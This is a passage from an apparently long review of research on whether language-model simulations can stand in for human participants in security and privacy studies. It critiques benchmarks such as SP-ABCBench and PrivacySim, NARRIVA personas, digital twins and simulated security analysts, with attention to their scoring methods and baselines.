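It is not entirely clear from the benchmark's description whether the researchers adjusted the ratio. They write that behaviour scores reflect the published direction and magnitude, and for five of the eleven tests the appendix adds that results closer to the published figure are better. But dividing the simulated ratio by the human one would not solve the problem, because a perfect match would then give a ratio of 1 and score 50, while exaggeration would still score higher. The score of 76.14 also suggests that they used the formula as printed, because the formula gives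 exactly that score if all 100 participants disclose on the casual page and 9 of 100 disclose on the professional one. The raw answers, which Li and colleagues promised to release, would show whether they adjusted the ratio.

Li and colleagues recommend testing a combination of model, persona and prompt on SP-ABCBench before relying on it. But a team that picks the combination with the highest behaviour score could choose the one that exaggerates most. The team can avoid this by comparing the simulated percentages directly with the human ones.

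### Results by type of test

Attitude tests had the highest average, 65.9, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Behaviour tests had the lowest, 56.1. Half of the behaviour results were 51.5 or lower, which corresponds to a simulated effect ratio of 1.15 or less. So in about half of these cases, the change that had influenced people either had very little effect on the simulated participants or moved them in the wrong direction.

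Scores on the coherence tests averaged 59.2, with a median of 76.5. The simulations tended either to preserve a relationship well or to lose it completely. They may fail because simulated participants often answer too uniformly. When answers vary little, even a small difference between men and women produces a large *t*-statistic, and the score can fall to zero.

The best model varied by measure. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the smallest, led on attitudes with 78.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on coherence with 70.3, and Gemini 3.0 Flash on behaviour with 67.1. The overall averages of 50 to 64 come from runs with demographic personas. Scores on individual tests ranged from 0 to 100, with 27% at 80 or above and 13% at 90 or above, but no model came close to 90 across all thirty tests.

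Richer personas barely changed the overall average, which stayed between 58.7 and 59.5 for all four kinds, but the best kind of persona depended on the type of test. On attitude tests, personas with general attitudes to security and privacy scored highest, at 71.9, and those tailored to the test scored lowest, at 54.5. On behaviour tests, the tailored personas scored highest, though by only two points.

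When asked about shredding or burning personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated participants with tailored personas gave the highest answer on a five-point scale, and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. With the more general personas, 461 gave the highest answer and 125 mentioned a practical obstacle, such as not owning a shredder. The tailored personas went wrong because their biographies had emphasised protecting privacy, and the model applied that emphasis to nearly everyone.

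Like the simulated pharmacists, tailored personas may give answers that only reflect what the researchers wrote into their biographies. When Li and colleagues re-ran published experiments, they already knew which detail of the situation had mattered to people. A company testing a new permission prompt would have to guess which detail to include.

### Prompts based on privacy theory

Li and colleagues also tried adding an instruction based on privacy calculus and bounded rationality. They told the model that people quickly weigh benefit, trust, effort and risk, and that people usually go along with a request that feels clear and familiar but hesitate when one seems vague or unnecessary.

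Across four models, the theory prompt raised the average score by 2.55 points. Coherence rose by 3.4 points and behaviour by 3.1, but attitudes fell by 1.9, which fits the privacy paradox. One persona first chose 5 out of 5 when asked whether it was extremely motivated to keep its accounts safe. With the theory prompt, it chose 3 and explained that it balanced security against convenience. The second answer may better reflect how people act, but it matches their questionnaire responses less closely.

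The models' explanations changed more between prompts than their decisions did. In the shoplifting test, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 explanations under the ordinary prompt and in 61 of 100 under the theory prompt. But the models chose to keep the theft to themselves in 79 of the 100 responses under the ordinary prompt and 90 of the 100 under the theory prompt.

All four models improved overall, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but the gain is small compared with the variation between tests. Scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, so an average over thirty tests has a standard error of about five. Comparing prompts on the same tests removes part of that uncertainty, but a different set of thirty experiments could easily have produced a gain of zero or of five points. Li and colleagues ran no significance tests, reasoning that the simulations gave nearly the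 same results each time, so they could have made any difference significant by running more of them. More runs would reduce the uncertainty from variation between runs, but would not show how far the result extends to other experiments.

### Control over disclosure

One of the benchmark's tests comes from *Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein. They proposed that people who feel in control of their information may disclose more of it, even when the risk is higher, much as drivers who wear seat belts may drive less carefully.

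In the first of three experiments, 132 students filled in a survey for a new campus networking site. Half of them learned that the site would publish their profile. The others learned that it would publish only half the profiles, chosen at random. The second group faced less risk, because their answers might never appear, but they also had less control over the outcome. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. A simulation that reproduced this ratio of 1.31 exactly would score 53.

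The second experiment also varied the audience. Students answered fewer intrusive questions if faculty could also see the site, but this made much less difference when publication was certain than when it was uncertain. In the third experiment, Brandimarte and colleagues gave some students a box to tick if they agreed to the publication of all their answers about matters such as stealing and drug use, and all of them ticked it. Those who were also asked to release their gender, age and country of birth agreed to that too, although these facts made them much easier to identify.

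Human participants disclosed more when they had more control over their answers. SP-ABCBench reduces the test of this finding to one question, which asks whether the person has ever fantasised about something shameful. Simulated participants can answer honestly or decline. Some are told only that their answers will go into a report, while others are also told that they can review their answers afterwards and decide which to include. In some configurations, the simulated participants did the opposite of the human participants, disclosing less when they had more control.

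This reversal is hard to explain as excessive rationality. In the benchmark's version, extra control reduces the risk because participants can answer now and withdraw the answer later, so a perfectly rational participant would disclose at least as much with that option as without it. More likely, the added text about control primed the model on privacy and made its answers more cautious. People sometimes react to reassurances this way too, but the human participants in these experiments did not.

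The printed scoring rule for this test also seems to be wrong. The appendix divides disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control and counts a ratio above 1 as a match with the human result. Under this rule, a simulation that reversed the human finding would score above 50, and one that reproduced it would score below 50. The error may be only in the text, but if it is also in the code, the scores for this test are inverted.

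### A link to a privacy policy

In another test, simulated participants reach a website's sign-up page and enter either real information or information that is fake or partial. Half of them see a page with a link to a privacy policy.

Of every 100 personas with general security and privacy attitudes, 99 or 100 gave fake information whether or not the page had a link, so the link had no measurable effect. With tailored personas, all 100 gave fake information when the link was missing, but only 21 did when it was there. In their explanations, they treated the link as a sign that they could trust the site.

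A team that ran only the first simulation would conclude that a visible privacy policy is useless, while a team that ran only the second would conclude that it is nearly essential. The two teams could be using the same model and sign-up page and differ only in how they wrote the simulated participants' biographies.

Li and colleagues write that the second result closely matches the published effect, for which they cite *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus* by Hoofnagle and Urban (2014). This law-review article criticises the idea of a "privacy pragmatist" who knowingly trades privacy for services, arguing that consumers badly misunderstand what businesses do with their data. It is unclear which human figures in it would correspond to real information from 79 people with a link and from nobody without one. *The Federal Trade Commission and Consumer Privacy in the Coming Decade* supports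 the direction of the effect, reporting that most consumers take the words "privacy policy" to mean that a site will protect their information and not share it. But this is evidence of what people believe and does not measure how many of them type in their real names.

The simulated result also seems implausible. Some real people would surely give their own name on a sign-up page without a privacy link, if only because they hadn't looked for one. Yet this simulation would get a very high score because its ratio, 79 to 0, is infinite. If the formula's cap applies, it gets the full 100 points.

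### Why stronger models did no better

In their earlier work on Turing Experiments, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play ordinary people answering obscure factual questions. Some of the more advanced models answered far too accurately, which the researchers called the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Li and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with security and privacy, where people are often busy, inconsistent or mistaken, and a capable model may produce choices that are too sensible.

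The results offer some evidence that smaller models score higher than larger ones. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 61.0 and GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 63.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.5. On attitude tests, tailored personas also hurt larger models' scores more. GPT-5's score fell from 67.6 to 40.4, while GPT-4.1 Nano's rose from 78.6 to 81.9.

But much of the larger models' apparent disadvantage comes from GPT-4.1. The larger OpenAI models averaged 56.5, compared with 60.3 for the smallest ones. Without GPT-4.1, the remaining two, both versions of GPT-5, average 59.5. GPT-4.1 also accounts for the small advantage of newer models. GPT-5 and its smaller variants averaged about three points more than the GPT-4.1 family, but without GPT-4.1 itself, the older family would be slightly ahead.

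The models' ranking also depends on the personas. With invented biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from tenth place to third, and the smaller Flash-Lite fell from first to ninth. GPT-4.1 came last with demographic personas but sixth with personas that included general attitudes to security and privacy. Li and colleagues report that the rankings remain stable when they change how strictly the formulas penalise errors, but their own figures show an exception with tailored personas, where halving the tolerance for errors in correlations moves GPT-4.1 from tenth place to third and GPT-5 Nano from third to eighth.

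The cleanest comparison is between GPT-5 with and without extra time to reason. If too much careful thought caused the problem, the extra time should have made its score noticeably worse. The score fell from 60.0 to 59.1, which is too small a change to show much. Instructing models to behave like ordinary, imperfect people did not bring a large improvement.

Hyper-accuracy may therefore explain some individual failures, such as the 754 simulated people who always shred their documents. But an explanation that fits at least as well is that the model followed the biography too closely. Someone whose biography stresses privacy may still throw a bank statement in the bin, but a model that is good at following instructions will tend to apply the biography to every answer. The remedy for excessive rationality would be prompts that encourage human error, whereas the remedy for following the biography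 too closely would be to make it less pointed. The benchmark does show that using a more capable model was not a reliable way to get a better simulation in 2025.

### More concern and more sharing

*(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?* (Cheng and Wang, 2025) compared language models with human participants on privacy concerns and choices. The models responded to context and often made reasonable choices. They tended to express more concern than people did, yet shared more information in realistic scenarios. Cheng and Wang saw patterns in these answers that fit privacy calculus and the privacy paradox.

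The models reproduced a well-known human inconsistency, which is a success in one sense. But if they overstate both concern and sharing, they exaggerate that inconsistency. A company that simulated a survey would then overestimate how many customers want a new privacy control. If it simulated their behaviour instead, it would overestimate how many will hand over their data anyway. The company could therefore justify either building the control or leaving it out, depending on which simulation it used.

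Simulated participants can be too cautious or not cautious enough. In SP-ABCBench, some distrusted every website, whatever it looked like, while Cheng and Wang found the opposite tendency in scenarios where people decide what to share. Both results may be right, since the studies used different tasks and prompts, but a simple correction, such as assuming that real people always share more than simulated ones, would not work for both.

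Cheng and Wang are more optimistic than Li and colleagues. They combined several personas with a generative adversarial network, in which one part learns to produce artificial data while another learns to tell it apart from real data. The resulting synthetic participants matched human preferences more closely across several datasets and contexts. Because such a network needs real answers to learn from, the improvement is evidence for simulation that builds on human data, but little evidence of what a model can do without it.

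### Believable and accurate simulations

Li and colleagues distinguish between a believable simulation, whose output seems plausible to a reader, and an accurate one, whose figures match those of real people. In the high-scoring simulation of the website experiment, one participant dismissed the casual page as a silly quiz with no real consequences. This is close to the original researchers' explanation for their human results, since students who saw the devil logo reported less concern about privacy. A reader would find the simulated explanation convincing, but the simulated effect was more than six times too large.

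Explanations are also weak evidence about why a model chose an action. Two members of Li and colleagues' team read samples of the explanations and then counted how often certain words appeared. The team presents the results as an aid to interpretation and warns against treating them as the definitive causes of the model's behaviour.

This difference is why Li and colleagues think simulations can help with brainstorming but not with estimating effect sizes. A convincing explanation doesn't help a team that needs to know whether a clearer warning will protect 2% or 20% more users.

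The personas that Asadi and colleagues use as "crash dummies" in security testing need not be typical, but they do need to make the mistakes that real people make. Li and colleagues found that simulated participants often applied security rules too broadly or behaved in idealised ways. A simulated user who gives every website a false name cannot show what happens when a hurried customer gives her real one. So a test in which no persona gets into trouble is poor evidence that a product is safe.

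### Which people and decisions the benchmark covers

The source studies are mostly American, and some of their samples are narrow. The gift-card experiment included only women at one mall, and the control experiments included only students from one university. Where Li and colleagues had to simulate American internet users in general, some of the mismatch may reflect differences between that population and the original participants. Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the model could simulate people in India or Brazil.

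The human results are also old. The experiment on confidentiality promises dates from 1992, and the gift-card and control experiments from the early 2010s. People have since lived through years of data breaches, consent banners and targeted advertising. If they now react differently, a model that simulated today's users correctly would score worse for not matching the older results. Repeating a few of the experiments with people today would show how much this matters.

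Each of Li and colleagues' behaviour tests consists of a single step, whereas real security decisions often depend on earlier events, such as how many warnings someone has already seen that day or whether a colleague has just had an account stolen. The simulations had no memory of such events, and the models could not spend the gift cards. Li and colleagues did not test personas based on long interviews or models trained on behavioural data, though they consider both promising.

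Some models' training data may also have included reports of these experiments. The control paradox, for example, is a named effect with its own literature. Such leakage would probably raise scores, so it is unlikely to explain the low averages, but it could explain some of the high ones. A model that reproduces a published finding from its training data may not be able to predict how people would respond to a new design.

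No SP-ABCBench results for newer models appear to have been published, so the results do not cover GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which played the customers in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*. The benchmark included no Claude model. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the newest model that Li and colleagues tested, scored almost eight points higher on behaviour than any other model. This could be an early sign of progress, or the model could have reacted more strongly than people do to each change in the situation, since either would raise its score.

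## How well simulations predict individual users and security experts

A simulation can get a group's totals right and still misjudge many of the people in it. Suppose 60 of 100 users refuse a permission, and so do 60 of the 100 simulated participants that represent them. If the simulated answers were matched to users at random, they would be right for only 52 users on average. Such errors may not matter to a company choosing one warning for all its customers, but they do matter if software sets a different default for each person, or if an AI agent has to predict whether its user would share a file.

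### Predicting people from a short profile

PrivacySim tests this kind of prediction, and the best model matched people's answers 40.4% of the time. Flemings and Annavaram built the benchmark from five published studies of AI products, partly because norms in this area are still forming and models are less likely to have learned them. They took 200 people from each study and up to ten answers from each person, for 9,400 answers in all. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted these answers from personas. Each persona contained only what the real person had reported about their demographics (in the three studies that released them), experience with AI tools and general attitudes to privacy.

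Four of the studies used scales with four or five options, but one used a scale from 0 to 100, where exact matches are rare. A prediction therefore counts as right if it meets a tolerance:

|predicted answer − actual answer| ≤ 0.15 × top of the scale

With five options, numbered 0 to 4, the tolerance is 0.6, so only the exact option counts as correct. On the 100-point scale, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 15 points of the actual answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five options and 25% with four. On the 100-point scale, it would be right between 16% and 31% of the time, because fewer possible guesses fall within 15 points of an answer at the end of the scale.

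| Topic of the study | Random guessing | Gemini 3.1 Pro with experience and attitudes | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot about health | 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| Chatbots in group chats | 20% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Uses of people's ChatGPT data | 16–31% | 41.8% | 55.6% |
| Permissions for AI agents | 25% | 42.7% | 54.0% |
| Personal data typed into chatbots | 20% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
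| Average | 20–23% | 40.4% | 48.8% |

The method in the last column uses no language model. For each question, it predicts that everyone gave the study's most common answer. Flemings and Annavaram warn that the comparison is uneven, because this method uses people's answers to the same question, including the one it is predicting. But one person's answer will rarely change which option is the most common, so most of the advantage comes from having asked other people. Someone who had asked them and predicted their most common answer for every user would have beaten the best model in all five studies. The method can't tell users apart, but its results show how much a human study helps even in predicting individuals.

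Health consultations were the hardest topic, although a healthcare assistant is Flemings and Annavaram's own example of where simulation could help.

With no persona, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36.3%, so the profile added about four points. This gain nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the tolerance to 0.25, which accepts the neighbouring option on a five-point scale. The model then scored 62.7% with the profile and 62.3% without it. At a tolerance of 0.5, it did slightly better without the profile. The profile helped the model choose the right option a little more often, but did not reduce its larger mistakes.

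Heavy users of AI were the hardest to predict. Across four of the models, accuracy was 36.5% for heavy users with little stated concern about privacy, 37.3% for heavy users with a lot of concern, and 42.4% for very concerned people with moderate AI experience. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treat familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share data, when some experienced users are more careful. A company that tested an AI agent on simulated heavy users could therefore give its most active customers default settings that share too much data.

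In many of the models, stated attitudes alone predicted answers less well than experience alone. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Their data offer only limited support for this explanation, because all the answers come from questionnaires and some of the "behaviour" is itself an attitude, such as whether group-chat bots would raise the person's privacy concerns. In the group-chat study, the "attitudes" in the persona were beliefs about which messages a bot can read, so a weak link between those beliefs and concern would not be an example of the paradox.

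Prompts that described privacy theories did not clearly improve predictions of individuals, although Li and colleagues found a small improvement for groups. When the persona included both experience and attitudes, Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3% with the ordinary prompt and no higher with any of three theories, while Gemma 4 31B lost about a point with the theories. Larger models also helped little. GPT-5.4 scored 39.3%, and its smaller version scored 38.0%.

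### Predicting people from their past decisions

NARRIVA, the method in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, uses a model to write five candidate personas from a person's earlier answers. Each persona is a short account of how that person makes privacy choices. A second model predicts the earlier answers from each persona. The program keeps the most accurate persona, then has a model list its errors and generate five corrected versions. After two rounds, further corrections bring little improvement. A model then uses the finished persona to predict the person's answer to a question that was not used to write it.

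The researchers tried this on five datasets:

- **Smart assistants:** 1,737 people judged whether a home assistant should share particular data with particular recipients. Each gave about 144 such answers, which the researchers reduced to "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
- **Pew surveys:** the Pew Research Center asked American adults about privacy in 2014 (607 people), 2019 (4,272) and 2023 (5,101). Most of the questions had several ordered options.
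- **Biometric login:** 830 American internet users rated, from 1 to 100, how willing they were to let a service continuously collect data such as voice prints.

Accuracy reached 87% on the smart-assistant data when each persona was built from about 116 of the person's earlier sharing decisions, and was about 65% to 70% on the Pew surveys. Across the five datasets, a model given personas was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than one with no personal data. Giving the model a persona worked about as well as giving it the person's whole answer history, and the persona was a fifth to a twentieth as long. A short persona is easier for a user to read and correct, but the information that makes it accurate is already in the history.

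Accuracy was above 95% for some people and below 40% for others. Predictable people tended to follow firm rules, such as never sharing biometrics. One unpredictable person would share fingerprints despite seeing a high risk, but refused to share voice prints despite finding them useful. People who gave neutral answers were also hard to predict. The researchers had dropped neutral answers from the smart-assistant data, which inflates the 87% figure.

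An assistant that acted on predictions with 87% accuracy would make more than a hundred mistakes a day if it decided each of the 837 daily permission checks in the Portuguese study separately. Some mistakes would only block a harmless request, but others would release data that the person wanted to keep private.

### Why 40% and 87% are not comparable

A coin toss gets half of all two-option questions right but only a fifth of five-option questions. One rough correction is to ask how far a method gets from random guessing towards a perfect score:

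corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Test | Information about each person | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacySim | Experience and attitudes | 40.4% | 20–23% | 22–25% |
| NARRIVA, smart assistants | 16 answers about attitudes | 67% | 50% | 34% |
| NARRIVA, smart assistants | About 116 sharing decisions | 87% | 50% | 74% |

The corrected gap between PrivacySim and NARRIVA's best result shrinks by more than half when NARRIVA is also limited to attitudes. Much of the gap therefore comes from NARRIVA's use of past decisions.

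The correction still doesn't account for how lopsided the answers are. One smart-assistant question asked about sharing thermostat history with an entertainment service, and 47 of 54 people found this unacceptable. Predicting "unacceptable" for everyone would have been right for those 47, and NARRIVA was right for 50. The researchers compared their personas with raw answer histories and with an unpersonalised model, but not with always predicting the most common answer, which was the stronger baseline in PrivacySim. It is therefore unclear how much of the 87% reflects knowledge of individuals.

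NARRIVA may work well because someone has already collected the human data. Its drop from 87% to 67% fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two versions differed in the number of answers (116 and 16) as well as their type. The biometric study separates these two factors better, and in it a few answers to closely related questions helped more than many answers to distantly related ones. Personas built from 12 answers about sharing biometric data reached 63%, while those built from 62 answers about risk, trust and other attitudes reached only 50%.

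The smart-assistant questions were closely related. They came from a grid of data types, recipients and purposes, and the model was tested on a random fifth of each person's answers. If someone refuses to share a camera's status with neighbours, visitors and siblings, a model given those answers can predict fairly well what she will say about house guests. To reach that accuracy, the original researchers had to ask each person about 116 questions to predict about 30 more.

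The method is more useful if old answers can predict responses to a new survey. The researchers tested this on the Pew data by comparing the overall distributions of simulated and human answers, because different people took each survey. An overlap of 78% means that 22% of the simulated answers would have to move to another option to match the human distribution. Answers from personas built from 2019 behaviour overlapped 78.2% with people's answers in 2023, while those from personas built from the 2023 survey itself did no better, at 78.0%. This is good evidence that a recent survey can replace part of a new one on similar topics.

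Personas built from 2014 behaviour did worse, with an overlap of 67.6% for 2023. The researchers attribute this to nine years of change in technology and habits, but too little data may explain it equally well. The 2014 survey had few questions about behaviour, so each of these personas rested on only four or five answers, compared with eleven or twelve for 2019. Personas built from about 37 attitude answers in the same 2014 survey reached 80.8% for 2023.

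### Interviews and people's own consistency

A long interview might supply the information a short profile lacks without asking dozens of near-identical questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhood to their views on current issues. A model then read each transcript and, playing that person, answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American life and opinion.

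The first version of this work produced a much-repeated figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was not the share of answers that the model got right. People don't always agree with themselves, so the researchers had participants retake the survey two weeks later and divided the model's accuracy by each person's own:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matched / share the person repeated

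Demographic personas scored about 70% on the same measure. The current version of the paper repeats the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures. Dividing them by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers, shows how generous the measure is:

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
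| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Predicting the sample's most common answer for every person therefore scores 75%. Using the interview adds ten raw points, which is a real gain but much smaller than a reader would infer from "87%".

A normalised score of 100%, which means a model matches people's own consistency, would be impressive, but higher scores are possible. Suppose people give their usual answer to yes-or-no questions 88.4% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers to the same question will then agree about 79.5% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 88.4% of the time, for a normalised score of 111% (88.4/79.5).

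Retests are still valuable, but Flemings and Annavaram do not report how often people repeat their answers in PrivacySim. If people repeated only 60% of their privacy answers, dividing by that rate would raise the best model's score from 40.4% to 67%. The score for always choosing the most common answer would also rise, to 81%, so the model would still score lower.

Park and colleagues also found that the interview transcripts directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. The researchers had removed questions that substantially repeated the interview, so people had mentioned these answers in passing. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A shorter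 interview might do nearly as well if it covers the right subjects.

Gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, did nearly as well as the language model. The trees reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, against 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. The trees had to learn from other participants' answers to each target question, while the language model did not. The language model's advantage is therefore on questions that nobody has answered yet, but no one can check its predictions on those questions until people answer them.

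Rich personas did not improve predictions of choices about real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. For the same people, rich personas had improved the same model's predictions of survey answers by 12 points. The games are the part of the study closest to a choice with consequences, although they are not security decisions.

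### Digital twins on new questions

A digital twin is a model that simulates a particular person from extensive data about them. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides the largest public dataset for building digital twins, with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans. Its first twins matched people's answers 87% as often as people matched their own when asked again, a result similar to that of the interview-based twins.

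In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave their twins the same questions. The researchers scored accuracy by how close an answer was to the person's own, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Personas with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and a model given no personal information scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

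The twins ranked people somewhat better than demographic personas did, with an average correlation with human answers of 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the personas. Ranking can be better even when individual answers are no more accurate. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, predictions of 3 and 5 are each one point off, as are predictions of 3 and 3, but only the first pair has the order right. A correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

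In the privacy study, the twins rated online targeting as less intrusive than their human counterparts did. An advertiser relying on the twins would therefore have underestimated these people's objections, despite having 500 answers from each of them.

Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for their main results, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to a generic model than to the real person. On the same check, Park and colleagues, using the later Claude Opus 5.5, found that their fullest simulations agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with a simulation that had no personal information (64%). The newer model may be part of the reason, but the questions also differed. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social attitudes from other social attitudes, while Peng and colleagues predicted answers on new topics. The failure on economic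 games suggests that a newer model alone is not enough.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested the released Twin-2K-500 twins on 12 experiments from the original data. In each experiment, people saw one of two versions of a question. The researchers tested how well the twins identified who gave unusually high or low answers among people who saw the same version. The median correlation was 0.028, which is close to zero.

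In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects it, the effect was fairly similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and their simulated twins (0.94), but the correlation between individual people and their twins was only 0.003. Another experiment had the highest individual correlation of the twelve, 0.26, yet its twins showed a slight effect in the wrong direction. Accuracy on group results therefore doesn't establish accuracy on individuals, or vice versa. The twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so these figures may understate how well newer models perform.

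### Simulated security analysts

Experts are harder to simulate because their answers depend on training and workplaces that outsiders rarely see. Giarimpampa and colleagues tested simulated staff of security operations centres in three settings and ran each model ten times.

In the first, the six recruited professionals answered a survey on AI use. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two small versions of Llama, then took the same survey, playing people with the same roles and backgrounds. For single-choice questions, the researchers counted exact matches. For questions that allowed several answers, they divided the number of options that both respondents ticked by the number that at least one ticked. For ratings, they compared medians. They used these measures to compare the experts with each other, each model with itself across runs, the models with one another, and the models with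 the experts.

Similarity between models and experts was low and "in most cases zero". The models also agreed little with each other, and repeated runs of the same model only partly overlapped. The paper describes its similarity measure as running from 0 to 1 but also says that it rescaled all measures to run from −1 to 1, so zero could mean either no agreement or the midpoint of the scale.

Six experts are too few for a general estimate of accuracy, especially since they disagreed widely. The survey also asked about facts of their workplaces, such as which tasks AI had automated. Neither a model nor a human colleague could tell whether a centre has bought an AI tool if told only that someone manages it and that it is in healthcare. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from missing information, which a better model would not supply.

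In the second setting, Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the models to reproduce overall percentages, rather than individual results, from an earlier study of 20 practitioners who sort through security alarms. The models gave nearly the same percentages in every run. These looked close to the practitioners' percentages when measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the overall shape of two distributions. But a chi-square measure, which divides each squared error by the human percentage, showed large mismatches for most models.

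The two measures differ mainly on rare answers. If 50% of practitioners choose an option and the model predicts 60%, the chi-square contribution is 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02. If 5% choose it and the model predicts 15%, the contribution is 0.1² / 0.05 = 0.2, ten times as much. In security, a rare answer may be the important one, such as an analyst's report that nobody checks a certain kind of alarm. But in a group of 20, 5% is one person, so part of the mismatch could come from who happened to take part.

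The third setting better tests whether the models track change over time. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published surveys of these centres every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the six models and the older GPT-3.5-turbo to reproduce each year's results. The models again gave stable answers, but these were far from the human figures in every year and did not follow the changes in them. Agreement was no better for years before a model's training data ended, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the published results.

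In every yearly survey, the models' answers matched each other across runs much more closely than they matched practitioners' answers, so getting the same percentages on every run did not show that the models were accurate. Where human experts gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers, the models tended towards moderate ones that resembled general best practice. A company using them to decide which alarms its analysts can safely ignore could end up with a description of how a centre should work.

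All the models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones might track the yearly surveys better. A fairer test of predictions about individual experts would include more experts, ask them for judgements as well as facts about their workplaces, and have other human experts make the same predictions from the same descriptions. If experienced analysts could not predict a colleague's answers from her job title and sector, a model's failure would be due more to the limited information in the persona than to the model.

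## Conditions under which simulated answers are unreliable

Average accuracy scores hide large differences between questions, and a team needs to know which of its questions a simulation is likely to get wrong. Most of the evidence comes from political polls, psychology experiments and market research, because those fields have many more human answers for comparison than security and privacy do. The exact error rates from those fields are a poor guide to how well a simulation will predict people's responses to a login prompt or a phishing email. The causes of the errors are more likely to apply, since many of them lie in how developers train models and how researchers prompt them.

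### Effects that are absent in people

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects. But where the original study had found no significant effect, the simulations produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of cases.

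A medical test that came back positive for 80% of sick patients and 75% of healthy ones would be nearly useless, and the same reasoning applies here:

odds after = odds before × P(simulated effect | real effect) / P(simulated effect | no real effect)

With Cui and colleagues' figures, the fraction on the right lies between 73/83 = 0.88 and 81/68 = 1.19. A team that gives a new warning a 50% chance of working should therefore put the chance between 47% and 54% after a significant simulated result. This rough calculation assumes that the effects missing from the human studies were absent, but some of those studies may have been too small to detect them. A large simulated effect may also be better evidence than a small one, even if both are significant.

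According to Li Ning, who led the research, in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, simulated answers vary less within each group because repeated calls all go to the same model, while people are distracted and differ from each other. Suppose a warning raises average caution by 2 points on a 100-point scale, with 200 participants per version. If human answers have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, and a difference of that size could easily be chance. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.5, and the same 2 points are highly significant. The simulated effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones on Fisher's *z*, the scale that Cui and colleagues used. At that ratio, a human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated one of 0.38 to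 0.54.

In Facebook's experiment on two-factor login, neither the promise of a quick setup nor the headline about the company's responsibility raised clicks. Both sound persuasive, so a simulation could well have predicted that they would work. A company that relied on that prediction might expect extra sign-ups and spend less on detecting stolen passwords.

*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found, by contrast, that models seldom reproduced effects that had failed to replicate in people. However, Cui and colleagues examined cases where the original study had found no effect, while the 2025 paper examined published effects that later studies failed to confirm. Researchers have written extensively about some of those failed replications, so the models may have learned which findings are doubtful. No such literature exists for a new security prompt,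 so Cui and colleagues' result is the safer guide.

Simulations do even worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46% to 63% of them. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covered 133 findings about media effects, and its simulations reproduced 76% of main effects but only 27% of interactions (six of 22). Interactions also replicate poorly in human studies, so unreliable original findings may explain part of the gap. Many security questions involve interactions, such as whether a warning that stops newcomers also stops people who have dismissed it twenty times.

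### Rare responses

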